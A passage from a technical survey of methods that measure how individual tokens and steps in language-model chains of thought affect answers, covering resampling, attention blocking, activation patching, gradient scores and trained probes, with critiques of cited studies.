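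With 20 rollouts, the 95% margin is about 20 percentage points at the 30% success rate and 18 at the 80% rate. The 50-point jump has a margin of about 27 points, so it is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The new rate lasted for many tokens, which makes chance less likely to explain the jump. But the experimenter picked the example because it looked interesting, and such examples tend to overstate the effect. If the whole jump is due to "anterior", the alternative tokens must have succeeded about 22% of the time on average, since 0.14 × 0.80 + 0.86 × 0.22 ≈ 0.30.

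The word "anterior" probably matters because it commits the model to a correct claim, which the model can then use. A researcher could check this by having the model write that the structure lies in front of the muscle and to one side, without using "anterior". If the success rate rises as much as it does with "anterior", the effect comes from the claim, and the word is only one way to begin it. The opposite test would keep "anterior" and change the rest of the sentence.

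Further evidence suggests that many pivotal tokens select what comes next. *Neural Chain-of-Thought Search* (2026) reports that, in two small reasoning models, "Wait" began a step of reflection more than 90% of the time. The success rate after "Wait" is therefore an average over the checks that might follow it. In *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (2026), continuations that branched off in the middle of a step were much more similar to each other than those that branched off between steps. Most of the variety thus comes from the choice of step, which favors ranking sentences or steps first.

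Bachmann and colleagues describe a stranger case, in which the model's success rate jumped once it wrote the word "corresponding". Without that word, the model tended to continue with unnecessary calculations and reach wrong values. They suggest the word led the model to write out the values it needed. The *Phi-4* report gives a similar algebra example, in which a pivotal token led the model to cross-multiply. The alternative method was equally valid, but this model was more likely to make a mistake with it.

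Numbers are the clearest exception. In one response that Ko and colleagues studied, the model wrote 7 where it needed a 3 while factoring 1,092, so the token was itself the error. In a physics question from *Forking Paths*, GPT-3.5 had a 54% chance of starting its result with 9 and a 29% chance of starting with 8. The answer options included both 9.8 and 8.9, so the first digit largely determined the answer.

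Token scores within a sentence also depend on word order. Once the model has written "anterior", the words "and lateral to this muscle" may be almost certain to follow, so they have almost no advantage even though the claim is incomplete without them. Anyone who highlights the top-scoring token should therefore also show the whole sentence and give the success rate before the sentence, after that token and at the end of the sentence.

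## Intervening on attention and activations

Editing a token changes everything the model computes from it. Researchers with access to the model's weights can make narrower changes. They can stop the model from attending to one sentence while it processes later ones, or replace its internal representation of a number without changing the written number. Outside researchers can't do this with most commercial systems, because the weights aren't available to them.

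The models in these studies are transformers, which keep a long list of numbers for each token, called its residual stream. Each layer in turn adds an update to this list, and the values at a given layer are the token's activations. In every layer, components called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. For each token, a head gives that token and all earlier ones weights that add up to 1 and set how much it copies from each. During a single pass over a text, attention is the only way for one token to affect the computation at another.

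### Blocking attention to a sentence

To measure how a sentence affects the ones after it, Bogdan and colleagues run the model over a finished chain twice, once normally and once with all attention from later tokens to that sentence blocked in every layer and head. They compute the KL divergence between the two sets of next-token predictions and average it, on a log scale, over each later sentence. A chain of 144 sentences takes 145 passes, enough to score about 10,300 pairs of sentences without generating any text.

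In the chain about the binary digits of 66666, this method linked sentences that were far apart. In sentence 12, the model decided to double-check its first answer of 20. Hiding that sentence strongly affected sentence 43, which states the new answer of 19, and sentence 66, which attributes the difference to leading zeros. The method also linked the decimal value in sentence 32 to sentence 59, where the model confirmed it after a recheck.

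Bogdan and colleagues intend these scores to capture direct effects, whereas resampling measures total effects. The scores do not fully isolate direct effects, because hiding a sentence also changes the activations of the sentences in between, even though their wording stays fixed. The fixed text also often repeats the hidden content. For example, sentence 33 repeats the decimal value from sentence 32, so the value is still available to the model when sentence 32 is hidden.

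In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) measured how much such nearby text matters. Dalton had three successive training versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model, add numbers of up to six digits while writing out the working. Some lines apply a carry from the previous column, such as "5 + 1 (carry) = 6". When Dalton hid one of these lines and let the model write the rest, the digit in that column changed hardly more often than when a random line was hidden. The line before usually states the carry, and hiding both lines disrupted the final version of the model significantly more than hiding a random pair. Hiding both also disturbed other digits and sometimes kept the model from finishing, so losing the carry can't explain the whole effect.

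A high score on fixed text doesn't mean the answer would change, either. For the final version of the model, hiding a line in the last fifth of the chain produced an average divergence of 0.489 nats in the answer's tokens, against at most 0.107 for lines further back. But hiding lines from any part of the chain did not, on average, lower the probability of the answer the model had given. The divergence came from probability moving among other tokens, which is the weakness of KL scores noted earlier, so researchers should also record the answer's probability.

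Blocking attention to several related tokens at once gives clearer results. *KisMATH* (2025) maps which parts of a math solution depend on which others, then blocks attention to all the tokens along a path of reasoning. Blocking them significantly increased the model's uncertainty about the answer.

### Receiver heads

Attention weights can also point to important sentences without intervention. Bogdan and colleagues looked for "receiver heads", which are attention heads that concentrate on a few earlier sentences. For each head, they averaged the attention each sentence receives from sentences at least four places later. They then computed the kurtosis of these averages, which is high when a few values stand far above the rest. The kurtosis would be about 98 if one sentence in 100 received all the attention, and 1 if half the sentences shared all of it equally.

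Some heads consistently behaved this way. Their kurtosis scores on half of the problems correlated at 0.67 with their scores on the other half. The 16 heads with the highest scores also tended to attend most to the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60 between pairs of heads, although randomly chosen heads already reached 0.45. Receiver heads attended most to plans, expressions of uncertainty and self-checks, and very little to calculations.

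Bogdan and colleagues then tested whether the model needs these heads. They chose 32 math problems that R1-Distill-Qwen-14B solved between 10% and 90% of the time, switched off some of its 1,920 heads, and ran it 16 times on each problem. As a control, they switched off the same number of other heads in the same layers.

| Heads switched off | Accuracy without receiver heads | Accuracy without other heads |
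|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1% | 64.1% |
| 256 | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| 512 | 27.7% | 37.3% |

Switching off 128 heads, whether receiver heads or others, made no significant difference. At 512 heads, the gap between the two kinds was significant (p = 0.02), but the model had lost more than a quarter of its heads and was failing on most problems. The experiment shows that receiver heads matter somewhat more than other heads for accuracy, but not that the sentences they attend to matter more, because those heads may also serve other functions.

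A sentence's position also affects its score. A head's attention weights always add up to 1, so later in a chain they are spread over more sentences, which lowers the scores of late sentences. But sentences get more attention from those that follow closely, and late sentences have only close followers, which raises their scores. Bogdan and colleagues see no reason for these two biases to cancel, though in exploratory checks they found no sign that position invalidated their results. It is safer to compare receiver-head scores only between sentences at similar positions.

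It is also unclear whether reasoning models depend on receiver heads more than other models do. The most-attended sentences received 1.8 times as much attention from these heads in the Qwen reasoning model as in its base model, but Bogdan and colleagues found no such difference for R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

### Copying activations between runs

Activation patching changes what a token contributes without hiding it. A researcher runs the model on two inputs, saves the activations from one run, and inserts some of them into the other at chosen tokens and layers. The model then uses this mixture to compute everything downstream. The meaning of the result depends on which run supplies the activations.

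Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, insert activations from a run without reasoning into the tokens of a chain of thought. They measure how far the log probability of a reference answer drops, and compare it with the drop from patching the same number of random tokens outside the chain:

CoT Mediation Index = (chain drop − control drop) / (chain drop + control drop)

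They set the index to zero when it is negative or when both drops are tiny. If patching the chain causes a drop of 2 nats and the control patch causes a drop of 0.5, the index is 1.5/2.5, or 0.6. The average index was low for all eleven models on about 20 questions from StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that call for several facts. It was 0.082 for Phi-4-mini-reasoning, 0.0065 for the much larger phi-4, and zero at every layer for Qwen3-4B. Two models have identical results in every column, which suggests a copying error.

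Sathyanarayanan and colleagues warn that a zero at a late layer doesn't prove that the model didn't use the chain's text, because attention may already have copied the relevant information to tokens outside the chain. Such copying can't explain Qwen3-4B's zeros at the earliest layers, but the choice of questions might, if the model could already answer them without a chain.

Patching in the opposite direction tests sufficiency. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, save the activations of every token in a chain, then insert one token's activations at the last prompt token of a run where the model has to answer a GSM8K problem immediately. A follow-up, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), labels each token by whether inserting its activations produces the correct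 answer. It includes chains that ended in a wrong answer, since activations from some of their tokens can still produce the right one.

Some positive labels have an uninteresting explanation. The follow-up patches late layers, where a token's activations largely encode the model's prediction of the next token. If the chain ends with "Answer: 18", patching in activations from the token just before 18 may make the model write 18.

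### Scoring every token with gradients

Patching tokens one at a time is slow. Measuring necessity and sufficiency for every token in a 4,208-token chain would take more than 8,400 passes, before repeating the test at different layers. MIST (Model-Internal Saliency for Token-level CoT compression), the method that Zhao, He and colleagues used to compare the two measures for individual tokens, replaces all these passes with an approximation. Let x be the question, c the chain, a the correct answer and hᵢ the residual stream of token i. The exact definitions are:

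Necessity = log P(a | x, c) − log P(a | x, c with hᵢ set to zero)

Sufficiency = log P(a | x, with hᵢ patched in) − log P(a | x)

The sufficiency patch goes into the final position of a run without a chain, as in the experiments of Mehrafarin and colleagues.

The approximation uses gradients. A gradient gives the rate at which the answer's log probability changes as each number in a residual stream changes. Multiplying each rate by the size of the proposed change, and adding up the results, predicts the total effect:

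Necessity ≈ gᵢ · hᵢ

Sufficiency ≈ g_final · (hᵢ − h_final)

Here g is the gradient at the position being changed. Suppose a residual stream had only two numbers, 2 and −1, with gradients of 0.3 and 0.1. Setting both numbers to zero should lower the log probability by 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.5 nats.

A backward pass, the calculation that produces gradients, computes them for every token and layer at once. MIST therefore needs only one backward pass through the run with the chain for all the necessity scores, and one through the run without it for all the sufficiency scores. It then averages over layers, giving more weight to layers whose updates push toward the answer. Finally, it puts the two scores on a common scale and combines them, weighting necessity at 0.6 and sufficiency at 0.4.

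On GSM8K chains from a small Qwen model, the approximate and exact scores agreed on 72% of the top 30% of tokens for necessity and 68% for sufficiency, against 30% expected by chance. That is good enough to shorten many chains, but an exact test would replace about three in ten of the top tokens. Like single deletions, gradients can give low scores to two tokens when either can make up for the loss of the other.

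To test the rankings, Zhao, He and colleagues kept the top-scoring 50% to 90% of tokens in each chain, trained the model on these shortened chains, and measured its accuracy on new problems. The table gives the average change in accuracy compared with training on full chains, in percent.

| Scorer | What it ranks tokens by | Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | Mistral-7B, GSM8K | Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH-500 | Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 |
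|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIST | Necessity and sufficiency | −2.4 | −1.3 | +5.3 | +1.2 |
| TokenSkip | A separately trained classifier | −4.3 | −2.1 | −4.1 | −2.3 |
| GoGI | Size of the gradient at one layer | −11.9 | −9.2 | −6.6 | −3.8 |
| Perplexity | How improbable the token was | −29.2 | −39.5 | −14.1 | −14.1 |
| Attention rollout | Attention accumulated over layers | −35.1 | −28.8 | −4.2 | −2.6 |
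| H2O | Attention received from the answer | −45.2 | −32.6 | −6.7 | −6.6 |

MIST did best in all four settings, although its lead over TokenSkip on Mistral-7B is small enough to be due to chance. The trained models wrote only 9% to 21% fewer tokens, because the training encourages shorter chains but doesn't enforce a length.

Part of MIST's advantage may come from a preference for numbers. When it kept half of all tokens, it kept 75% of the numbers, compared with 33% for perplexity and 22% for attention rollout. Zhao, He and colleagues didn't compare MIST with a rule that keeps every number first, which would show how much the gradients add. They also tested only instruction-tuned models with up to 8 billion parameters, so we don't know how accurate the method is on a reasoning model's much longer chains.

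### Patches with a predicted answer

A patch can lower the answer's probability merely by disrupting the model. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) use a stricter test, in which each patch should change the answer to a specific alternative.

Their tasks are chains of lookups. The prompt lists facts about things with invented names, and the model has to follow between two and six of them, writing down each intermediate result. For example, suppose the prompt states that the guard of Tavo is Relm, the river of Relm is Osk, and the river of Pindle is Yarb. Asked for the river of Tavo's guard, the model writes "Relm" as its first step and answers Osk. The test then has these stages:

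1. Change one fact in a copy of the prompt, so that Tavo's guard is Pindle.
2. Run the model on the copy and save its activations where it writes "Pindle" as the first step.
3. Return to the original prompt and chain, and insert the saved activations at "Relm" at one layer.
4. Let the model continue, and check whether it answers Yarb.

The name remains "Relm" throughout the text. The prompt always includes the facts the model needs to reason from the new name to the new answer.

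For Qwen3-4B, 76.9% of 851 patches at layer 8 changed the answer to the predicted one. When Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane put the same activations at random positions outside the step, 11.3% of patches produced the predicted answer. Patches made after the model had answered never changed the answer. The effect disappeared by layer 20 of 36, presumably because information from the step had already reached later tokens.

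Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane also replaced the name in the text itself, removed everything after it, and let the model continue. This produced the predicted answer in 88.2% of cases. In a matched comparison, 111 steps changed the answer only under text editing and 14 only under patching. They conclude that text edits overstate how much the model relies on its written steps, most of all on easy problems. The gap between the two methods was 20.2 points on problems with two lookups and 6.6 points on problems with six.

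The smaller Qwen3-1.7B had a lower success rate, 54.8% at its best middle layer. Its rate fell from 68.4% with two lookups to 29.7% with six, while Qwen3-4B's stayed between 75% and 79%. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane take the decline to mean that the weaker model's written steps become mere narration as problems get longer.

Another explanation is that the smaller model makes mistakes in the steps after the patch. After a patch at the second of six steps, it has to complete four more lookups correctly to reach the predicted answer. The study kept only runs in which the model solved the original problem, but did not require it to be able to solve the altered one. Qwen3-1.7B produced usable runs on only 120 of 250 problems, so it probably makes many mistakes on altered problems too. Its success rate after text edits was only 9 to 19 points higher at each length, so it also fell steeply, from at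 least 77% to less than 50%. Such mistakes would usually produce an answer that is neither the original nor the predicted one, but the study doesn't report separately how often the smaller model gave such answers.

The study is limited to artificial lookups, two small models from one family, and runs without random sampling. In mathematics or programming, it is much harder to construct an alternative step with a single predictable consequence.

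The lookup task also makes it easier to choose where to patch, because the model writes each intermediate result in a known place. Dalton tried to change a carry in Olmo's additions by patching the eight tokens just before the relevant column. In 64 controlled pairs of problems, this never produced the full answer that the new carry implied, even though simple classifiers could read the carry from the model's activations. The model may store the carry across more tokens or layers than the patch covered, so a failed patch is weak evidence that a piece of information is unused.

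### When an edit changes the mechanism

Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's CoT*, found the opposite problem with text edits. They studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, on the addition of three-digit numbers. To add 111 and 435, the model splits the second number into 400, 30 and 5, and then writes

111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546

Kang and colleagues put 256 such problems into a fixed format, changed one number in each, and checked the next number the model wrote. For example, if the second 511 becomes 611, a model that relies on that number should write 641 next. Across five kinds of step, the model wrote the number implied by the edit only 39.3% of the time on average. Even when it only had to copy the final sum from the previous step, it followed the edit about half the time.

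Taken at face value, this suggests that the model does not use much of the arithmetic it writes. Kang and colleagues tested this on the step that adds the tens, where the model followed the edit in only 21.1% of cases. They left the text unchanged and replaced the activations of the second 511 with those of a 611 from another problem, one layer at a time. Patches in layers 5 to 19 mostly made the model write the number that 611 implies. Patches in earlier or later layers mostly left the original sum in place.

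The late failures probably have the same explanation as in the lookup study. Kang and colleagues attribute the early failures to a check for inconsistencies. They argue that if the altered number is present from the start, the early layers detect the inconsistency and later attention avoids the number. A patch in the middle layers comes after that check.

To test this, they recorded the attention weights from 20 other unedited additions and forced the model to use those weights while it processed the edited chains. As a control, they did the same with weights from 20 edited additions.

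| Attention weights while processing the edited chain | Model follows the edit |
|---|---|
| The model's own | 21.1% |
| Recorded from edited chains | 14.7% |
| Recorded from unedited chains | 73.3% |

The model follows the edit when its attention works as it does in an ordinary chain. Forcing recorded weights on it is not enough by itself, since weights from edited chains had no such effect. Kang and colleagues conclude that the model normally relies on the written number, and that changing the number makes it rely on something else. If so, the edit altered the mechanism it was meant to test, and the 21.1% measures how the model handles an edited chain rather than an ordinary one.

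This is good evidence for that one step, but the results are less consistent at other steps. Weights from unedited chains generally made the model follow an edit more often, but they had the opposite effect at the step that first states the final sum. It is also unclear what the supposed warning signal is. Subtracting a direction associated with doubt and backtracking from the edited number's activations raised the 21.1% figure to 56.6%, but edited numbers did not, on average, differ from unedited ones along that direction.

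A further experiment by Kang and colleagues suggests that a mismatch between two copies of a number sets off the change. The number 511 appears twice in the chain, once as the result of the first sum and once as the start of the next. Changing only the first copy altered the next sum in 9.4% of cases, and changing only the second altered it in 21.1%. Changing both altered it every time. The chain then contained the false statement that 111 + 400 = 611, but the model still continued from 611, so an arithmetic error alone was not enough to make it abandon the written number.

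When the copies disagreed, the model usually wrote the original sum, whichever copy was wrong. It must have had another source, and Kang and colleagues think it worked the value out from the two numbers in the question. The results for the final answer were similar. The model states the sum twice before giving it to the user. Changing only the last statement never changed the answer, but changing both changed it 99.2% of the time. Both results are examples of the "or" case described earlier.

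### Why text edits look too strong in one study and too weak in the other

The model can do without the edited text more easily in the addition study than in the lookup study. In the lookup study, the edit replaces the only written statement of a step and removes everything after it. The names are invented, so the model can't remember the right one, and the prompt contains the information needed to continue from the new name. In the addition study, a second copy of the number contradicts the edit, and the sums are easy enough for the model to redo internally.

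The studies also judge text edits against different standards. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane compare them with patches at one layer, which probably miss some real dependence. Later tokens can still get information about the original name from the layers below the patch, and the patch covers only part of a name when the two names differ in length. As a control, they patched the underlying fact in the prompt and had the model write its whole chain again, and the answer changed in only 83% of cases. The model had no other source for that fact, so most of the remaining 17% must be failures of the patch. Text edits, at 88.2%, exceeded this supposed upper limit.

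Failed patches don't explain everything, though. Patches changed the answer about four-fifths as often as text edits did on problems with two lookups, but more than nine-tenths as often on problems with six, and patches should not fail more on shorter problems. A more natural explanation is that the model sometimes works out a two-step lookup before writing anything, then drops that result when the visible text implies a different one. In that case the text edit creates a dependence on the written steps that the ordinary run did not have, which is the reverse of what Kang and colleagues found.

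A text edit measures whether the model follows altered text, which can overstate or understate its reliance on the original. Before treating a low score as evidence that a step doesn't affect the answer, a researcher should search the chain for other statements of the same content and edit them all together. A high score is more convincing if patching the step also produces the predicted answer.

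Nobody has run both tests on chains that differ only in how often they state each result. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's task would suit this well. If duplication protects the additions from edits, the 88.2% figure should fall sharply when each lookup appears twice in the chain and the researcher edits only one copy. If the figure stays high, the additions more likely resist edits because the model can do the sums without the text.

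## Predicting importance with probes, attention scores and trained scorers

Resampling every sentence of an average chain takes about 14,500 rollouts. That is practical for a few dozen chains, but not for every chain a model in daily use produces. *Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?*, a paper from a 2026 workshop at the machine learning conference ICML, gives the amount of computation as its reason for predicting importance instead. The researcher measures importance by resampling on a subset of chains, trains a small program to reproduce the results, and then uses it to score each new chain in a single pass.

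Building a predictor takes four steps:

1. Label the steps in a set of chains, for example by resampling or deletion.
2. Extract features of each step, such as its wording, the attention it receives or the model's activations.
3. Train a classifier to predict the labels from the features. If the classifier is small and reads activations, it is called a probe.
4. Test it on chains from problems that were not in the training data.

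A predictor learns whatever its labels measure, so a probe trained on deletion labels will miss any backup steps that the deletion test missed, however accurately it predicts those labels.

### Searching for a small set of steps that is enough

The most detailed study of such probes is by Nikankin and colleagues, who label steps by removing many of them at once. They ran five reasoning models (GPT-OSS-20B, OLMo-3-7B-Think, and R1-Distill-Qwen with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters) on MATH-500 and on HARP, a larger set of hard math problems. They kept a chain only if it ended correctly and the model got at least four of five answers wrong when forced to answer without it. They then deleted the sentences that gave away the answer and dropped any chain that no longer led to the correct answer. This filter removed about two-thirds of the R1-Distill models' correct HARP chains, so the results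 cover only a selected subset of chains. Finally, they cut each remaining chain down to the shortest prefix that still led to the correct answer.

Within that prefix, they looked for the shortest set of steps that meets two conditions:

Sufficiency = share of five forced answers that are correct

Attainability = 1 − [PPL(subset) − PPL(full chain)] / [PPL(bare answer) − PPL(full chain)]

PPL stands for perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns lower probability to a text's tokens, given the problem. Suppose the perplexity is 2 for the full chain, 12 for the bare answer and 3.5 for the subset. Attainability is then 1 − (3.5 − 2)/(12 − 2), or 0.85. Both values have to reach 0.8.

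Testing every subset is impossible, so Nikankin and colleagues first use gradients to estimate how much each step influences each later one. Starting from the last step of the prefix, they work backward and collect the steps with the most influence on those already collected, using the strictest cutoff that still gives an adequate set. They then try removing the collected steps one at a time, least influential first, and undo any removal that breaks a condition. The remaining steps form the core.

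The table compares the size of the core with the sizes from two other versions of the search, one that removes steps in random order and one that uses Gemini-2.5-Pro to judge from the text which steps matter. Sizes are percentages of the steps in the prefix.

| Model | HARP, gradients | HARP, random | HARP, Gemini | MATH-500, gradients | MATH-500, random | MATH-500, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
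| GPT-OSS-20B | 23.0 | 26.2 | 31.7 | 30.8 | 33.4 | 42.5 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 26.4 | 29.7 | 41.0 | 22.1 | 26.0 | 31.4 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 27.0 | 29.2 | 41.4 | 23.1 | 24.8 | 35.0 |
| R1-Distill-14B | 28.1 | 32.1 | 40.7 | 27.8 | 30.0 | 41.6 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 26.3 | 24.1 | 35.3 | 18.0 | 21.8 | 34.1 |

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that activations identify important steps better than text does. But gradients beat random order by only 1.7 to 4.0 points in nine settings, and lost by 2.2 points for OLMo-3 on HARP. Most of the shrinking therefore comes from repeatedly removing a step and testing the rest, which works almost as well in random order. In every setting, Gemini did worse than random order, and this shortfall accounts for more than half of its gap to the gradient method. The random search has an advantage because it tests every step for removal instead of discarding some in bulk, but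 this also makes it slower.

The core isn't unique, either. As with greedy pruning, the order of removal decides which of two backup steps survives.

### Reading the labels from activations

For the probe, Nikankin and colleagues labeled the steps in the core as important and the steps discarded in the first stage as removable. They left the steps removed in the second stage unlabeled. These steps make up 40% to 53% of the prefix, which is only part of the chain. On average, the labels cover roughly 20% to 40% of a chain's steps. The probe's accuracy is unknown on the rest, many of which are borderline cases that a full ranking would have to order.

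The probe averages a step's activations over its tokens at every layer and passes the averages through a small neural network. Its accuracy was between 80.0% and 83.8% across the ten settings, on equal numbers of important and removable steps, where guessing would score 50%. Gemini-2.5-Pro classified 1,500 steps per setting from their text, with at most 60% accuracy.

That comparison is uneven because the probe learned from labeled examples, while Gemini had only a written definition. Gemini's definition also concerned whether a later sentence would lose its logical basis, but the labels record whether the model could still reach the answer, and a capable model can fill a logical gap by itself. ModernBERT, a text model that Nikankin and colleagues trained on the same labels, is a better comparison. It also did worse than the probe, though it is much smaller than most of the reasoning models.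 Du and colleagues trained text critics on their own labels, and these did reasonably well on incorrect responses but poorly on correct ones.

Activations are computed from the text, so they can't contain information the text lacks. The experiment shows only that the probe extracted the information more easily from activations than the other methods did from words. Nikankin and colleagues also ran one model's chains through another model and trained a probe on the second model's activations. The accuracy was about the same, so the information isn't specific to the model that wrote the chain.

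A trained probe does not transfer well between models. Applying one model's probe to another model's activations, after mapping them linearly onto the first model's, reduced accuracy from 77–83% to 65–70% within the R1-Distill family and to 50–67% between families. The mapping may have lost the relevant information, but in practice each model needs its own probe.

The probe's accuracy dropped by 8 to 25 points when the model processed a step without the problem or the preceding reasoning. Because a token's activations depend only on the text up to that token, the probe can score a step before the model writes the next one. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that models represent a step's importance in advance.

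This could let an engineer drop removable steps while the model is still reasoning. But the labels cover only the shortest adequate prefix, and finding where that prefix ends requires testing a finished chain. A live probe would also have to score the steps after that point, which were not in its training data.

### Possible explanations for the probe's accuracy

The labels come partly from the model's own gradients, so a probe that reads the same model's activations might just be recovering the gradient ranking. To check, Nikankin and colleagues trained probes on labels from the random-order search, which uses no gradients. These probes were still 74.9% to 82.6% accurate, while probes trained on randomly assigned labels scored 50%. This largely answers the concern. The random-order search also has only one stage, so it presumably leaves no middle group of steps unlabeled, which would make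 the result more reassuring.

The data split is a bigger problem. The paper describes an 80/20 split of the labeled steps but doesn't state that all steps from one problem went to the same side. If steps from the same chain appear in both training and test data, a probe can score well by recognizing the chain, because the share of removable steps varied widely between chains (a standard deviation of 21 to 27 percentage points). For example, if eight of a chain's ten labeled steps are removable, a probe that recognizes the chain can call all ten removable and be right 80% of the time.

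Hiding the context also hides most clues about which chain a step belongs to, and losing those clues could explain part of the 8-to-25-point drop. The test with randomly assigned labels can't rule this out, because such labels don't vary systematically between chains. Nikankin and colleagues also report the best test accuracy across 30 training rounds, which slightly inflates the figure. Splitting the data by problem and choosing the round on separate data would show how much of the 80% remains.

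Here, a step is "important" if it belongs to one small set of steps that is enough for the answer. Even an accurate probe for this property wouldn't identify steps that change the answer individually. Nikankin and colleagues found that changing a single step rarely has a measurable effect, whether they deleted it, replaced it with filler, paraphrased it, or replaced its activations with averages from other contexts. These labels are useful for shortening chains, but a safety researcher who wants to know which sentence led to a decision needs different ones.

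### Probes trained on rollouts

*Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?* uses such labels to train lightweight probes on hidden states, which predict the importance of each sentence as measured by resampling. The abstract reports "reliable accuracy" but gives no figure, so the result is hard to compare with the 80% that Nikankin and colleagues report. Even with a figure, the two results would measure different things, because a backup step can belong to a core and still have almost no effect when the model resamples it.

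The paper also argues that if a probe can predict resampling scores, the scores probably reflect the model's computation rather than artifacts of the measurement. Successful prediction would rule out pure noise, which is unpredictable, but the scores could still contain systematic errors. For example, noise biases the resampling scores of calculations upward, and a probe that recognizes calculations could learn to predict that bias.

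Accuracy on a balanced test set can also be very misleading about how useful a probe is on whole chains, where consequential steps are rare. Suppose 2% of steps are consequential, close to what Du and colleagues found with thinking mode off, and a probe classifies 80% of both consequential and other steps correctly. In 1,000 steps, it would flag 16 of the 20 consequential ones and 196 of the others, so only about 8% of its flags would be right. Such a probe could still help choose which steps to resample, cutting the number from 1,000 to 212, though it would miss four consequential steps.

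The most careful test of probes against rollouts gave mostly negative results. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) studied incorrect chains from 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, using separate problems for training and testing. They wanted to find the step where a chain becomes unrecoverable, meaning that the success rate is at most 10% there and at every later point they tested. This step is similar to the critical token described earlier, but is a whole step rather than a single token.

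Subhnil and colleagues compared their probes with a rule that ignores the chain's content and picks a step at a fixed fraction of its length. The rule does fairly well because unrecoverable steps tend to come late, with a median position 70% to 75% of the way through. For the 4B model, they trained a probe to find the unrecoverable step and tested it on 2,289 chains. It did not beat the rule in any of 10 runs. Averaging the outputs of several probes did beat the rule under one of two training settings, which suggests that the activations contain some information beyond position. For the 8B model, they tested only a probe trained to predict success rates, and it did worse than the rule in all five runs.

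Noisy labels may be part of the reason. Each label depends on only 4 to 16 rollouts at every second step, so even a perfect predictor would disagree with many of them, and the best achievable score is unknown. In many chains, the stored activations also came from slightly wrong positions. The study therefore can't show that the information is missing from the activations. The simple baseline is still useful, because a probe that matched the length rule would look impressive if compared only with random guessing.

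Subhnil and colleagues also tested a probe that predicts whether the final answer is correct. Its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random correct chain above a random incorrect one, was 0.81 for both models. A classifier that used no activations did almost as well, reaching 0.78 and 0.77 with eleven features of the text, such as the number of sentences and how often the model backtracks.

Training also affected how the probes ranked two kinds of failure. Some incorrect chains become unrecoverable partway through, while others could still have succeeded at every point tested. In pairs with one chain of each kind, the correctness probe for the 8B model gave the unrecoverable chain the higher score 76% of the time. A probe trained on success rates did so only 40% of the time, although it read activations from the same layers. The two probes also differed in architecture and training schedule,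 so the training labels may not be the only cause. Even if a probe can read a ranking from activations, the model may not use that ranking.

### Predicting easier properties

Whether a chain has settled on an answer is easier to label than the importance of each step. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) use the model's answer probabilities at the end of each step, which require no full rollouts. They find that a chain often switches in a single step from passing guesses to a stable answer, well before the reasoning ends. Their probes detect from the model's activations whether the switch has happened, including on new kinds of task. Stopping the reasoning at that point shortened chains by up to 55% with little loss of accuracy. The probes can therefore identify text to skip at the end of a chain, but they can't rank the steps before the switch.

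Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland (2026), in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, used a single chain of thought to predict two properties of the whole run: how often the model would give the same answer again, and how much the answer depends on each part of the prompt. To get labels, they ran the model 10 times on each original prompt and, for the second property, 10 times on each version with a part removed. They then trained a full copy of the model to predict these labels. The trained copy was more accurate than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 reading the same chains, and used less than a ten-thousandth of their estimated compute.

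These predictions don't cover individual reasoning steps, but the first could help decide which chains are worth ranking, replacing the need to sample about 50 answers from the prompt. Predictions were worse when only the small network on top was trained and the copied model was left unchanged. Probes on fixed activations, including those of Nikankin and colleagues, may therefore miss information that a predictor could use if the copied model were trained too.

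### Scores that never test the answer

Some methods save compute by scoring tokens without causal labels. *TokenSkip* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses an existing text classifier. *Dynamic Thinking-Token Selection for Efficient Reasoning in Large Reasoning Models* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) and *Think Clearly* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) use attention. All three papers aim to make reasoning more efficient or more accurate, and evaluate their scores mainly by the accuracy of the resulting system.

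| Method | What the score predicts or measures | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Xia and colleagues | Whether GPT-4 would label the token important | Accuracy after training on shortened chains |
| Guo and colleagues | Total attention the token will receive from the answer | Match with actual attention; accuracy with less memory |
| Choi and colleagues | Attention from an inserted end-of-thinking marker | Accuracy after deleting low-scoring text from memory |

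TokenSkip scores tokens with LLMLingua-2, a classifier that other researchers built to shorten prompts. They had GPT-4 label each token in a text as important or not, then trained a small language model to predict the labels. The model uses the text on both sides of a token, and the probability it gives to "important" is the token's score. It gives high scores to equations and low ones to connecting words such as "so" and "since".

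This score depends only on the text. If two models wrote the same chain but only one needed it to reach its answer, every token would get the same score for both. The score also conflicts with the mutual-information study described earlier, in which "So" was among the words that appeared most often at the peaks. GPT-4 was judging finished text, where a connecting word adds little, but the same word can affect what the reasoning model writes next.

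Xia and colleagues keep the highest-scoring tokens in each correct chain and train the model on the shortened versions. On GSM8K, this cut Qwen2.5-14B's average chain from 313 tokens to 181 and lowered accuracy by less than 0.4 points. When they aimed to halve Llama-3.1-8B's chains, accuracy fell more, from 86.2% to 78.2% on GSM8K and from 48.6% to 40.2% on MATH-500. They compared the method only with asking for shorter reasoning and cutting the output off, which doesn't test the ranking. In the head-to-head tests described earlier, greedy pruning and MIST both chose better training tokens than this method did.

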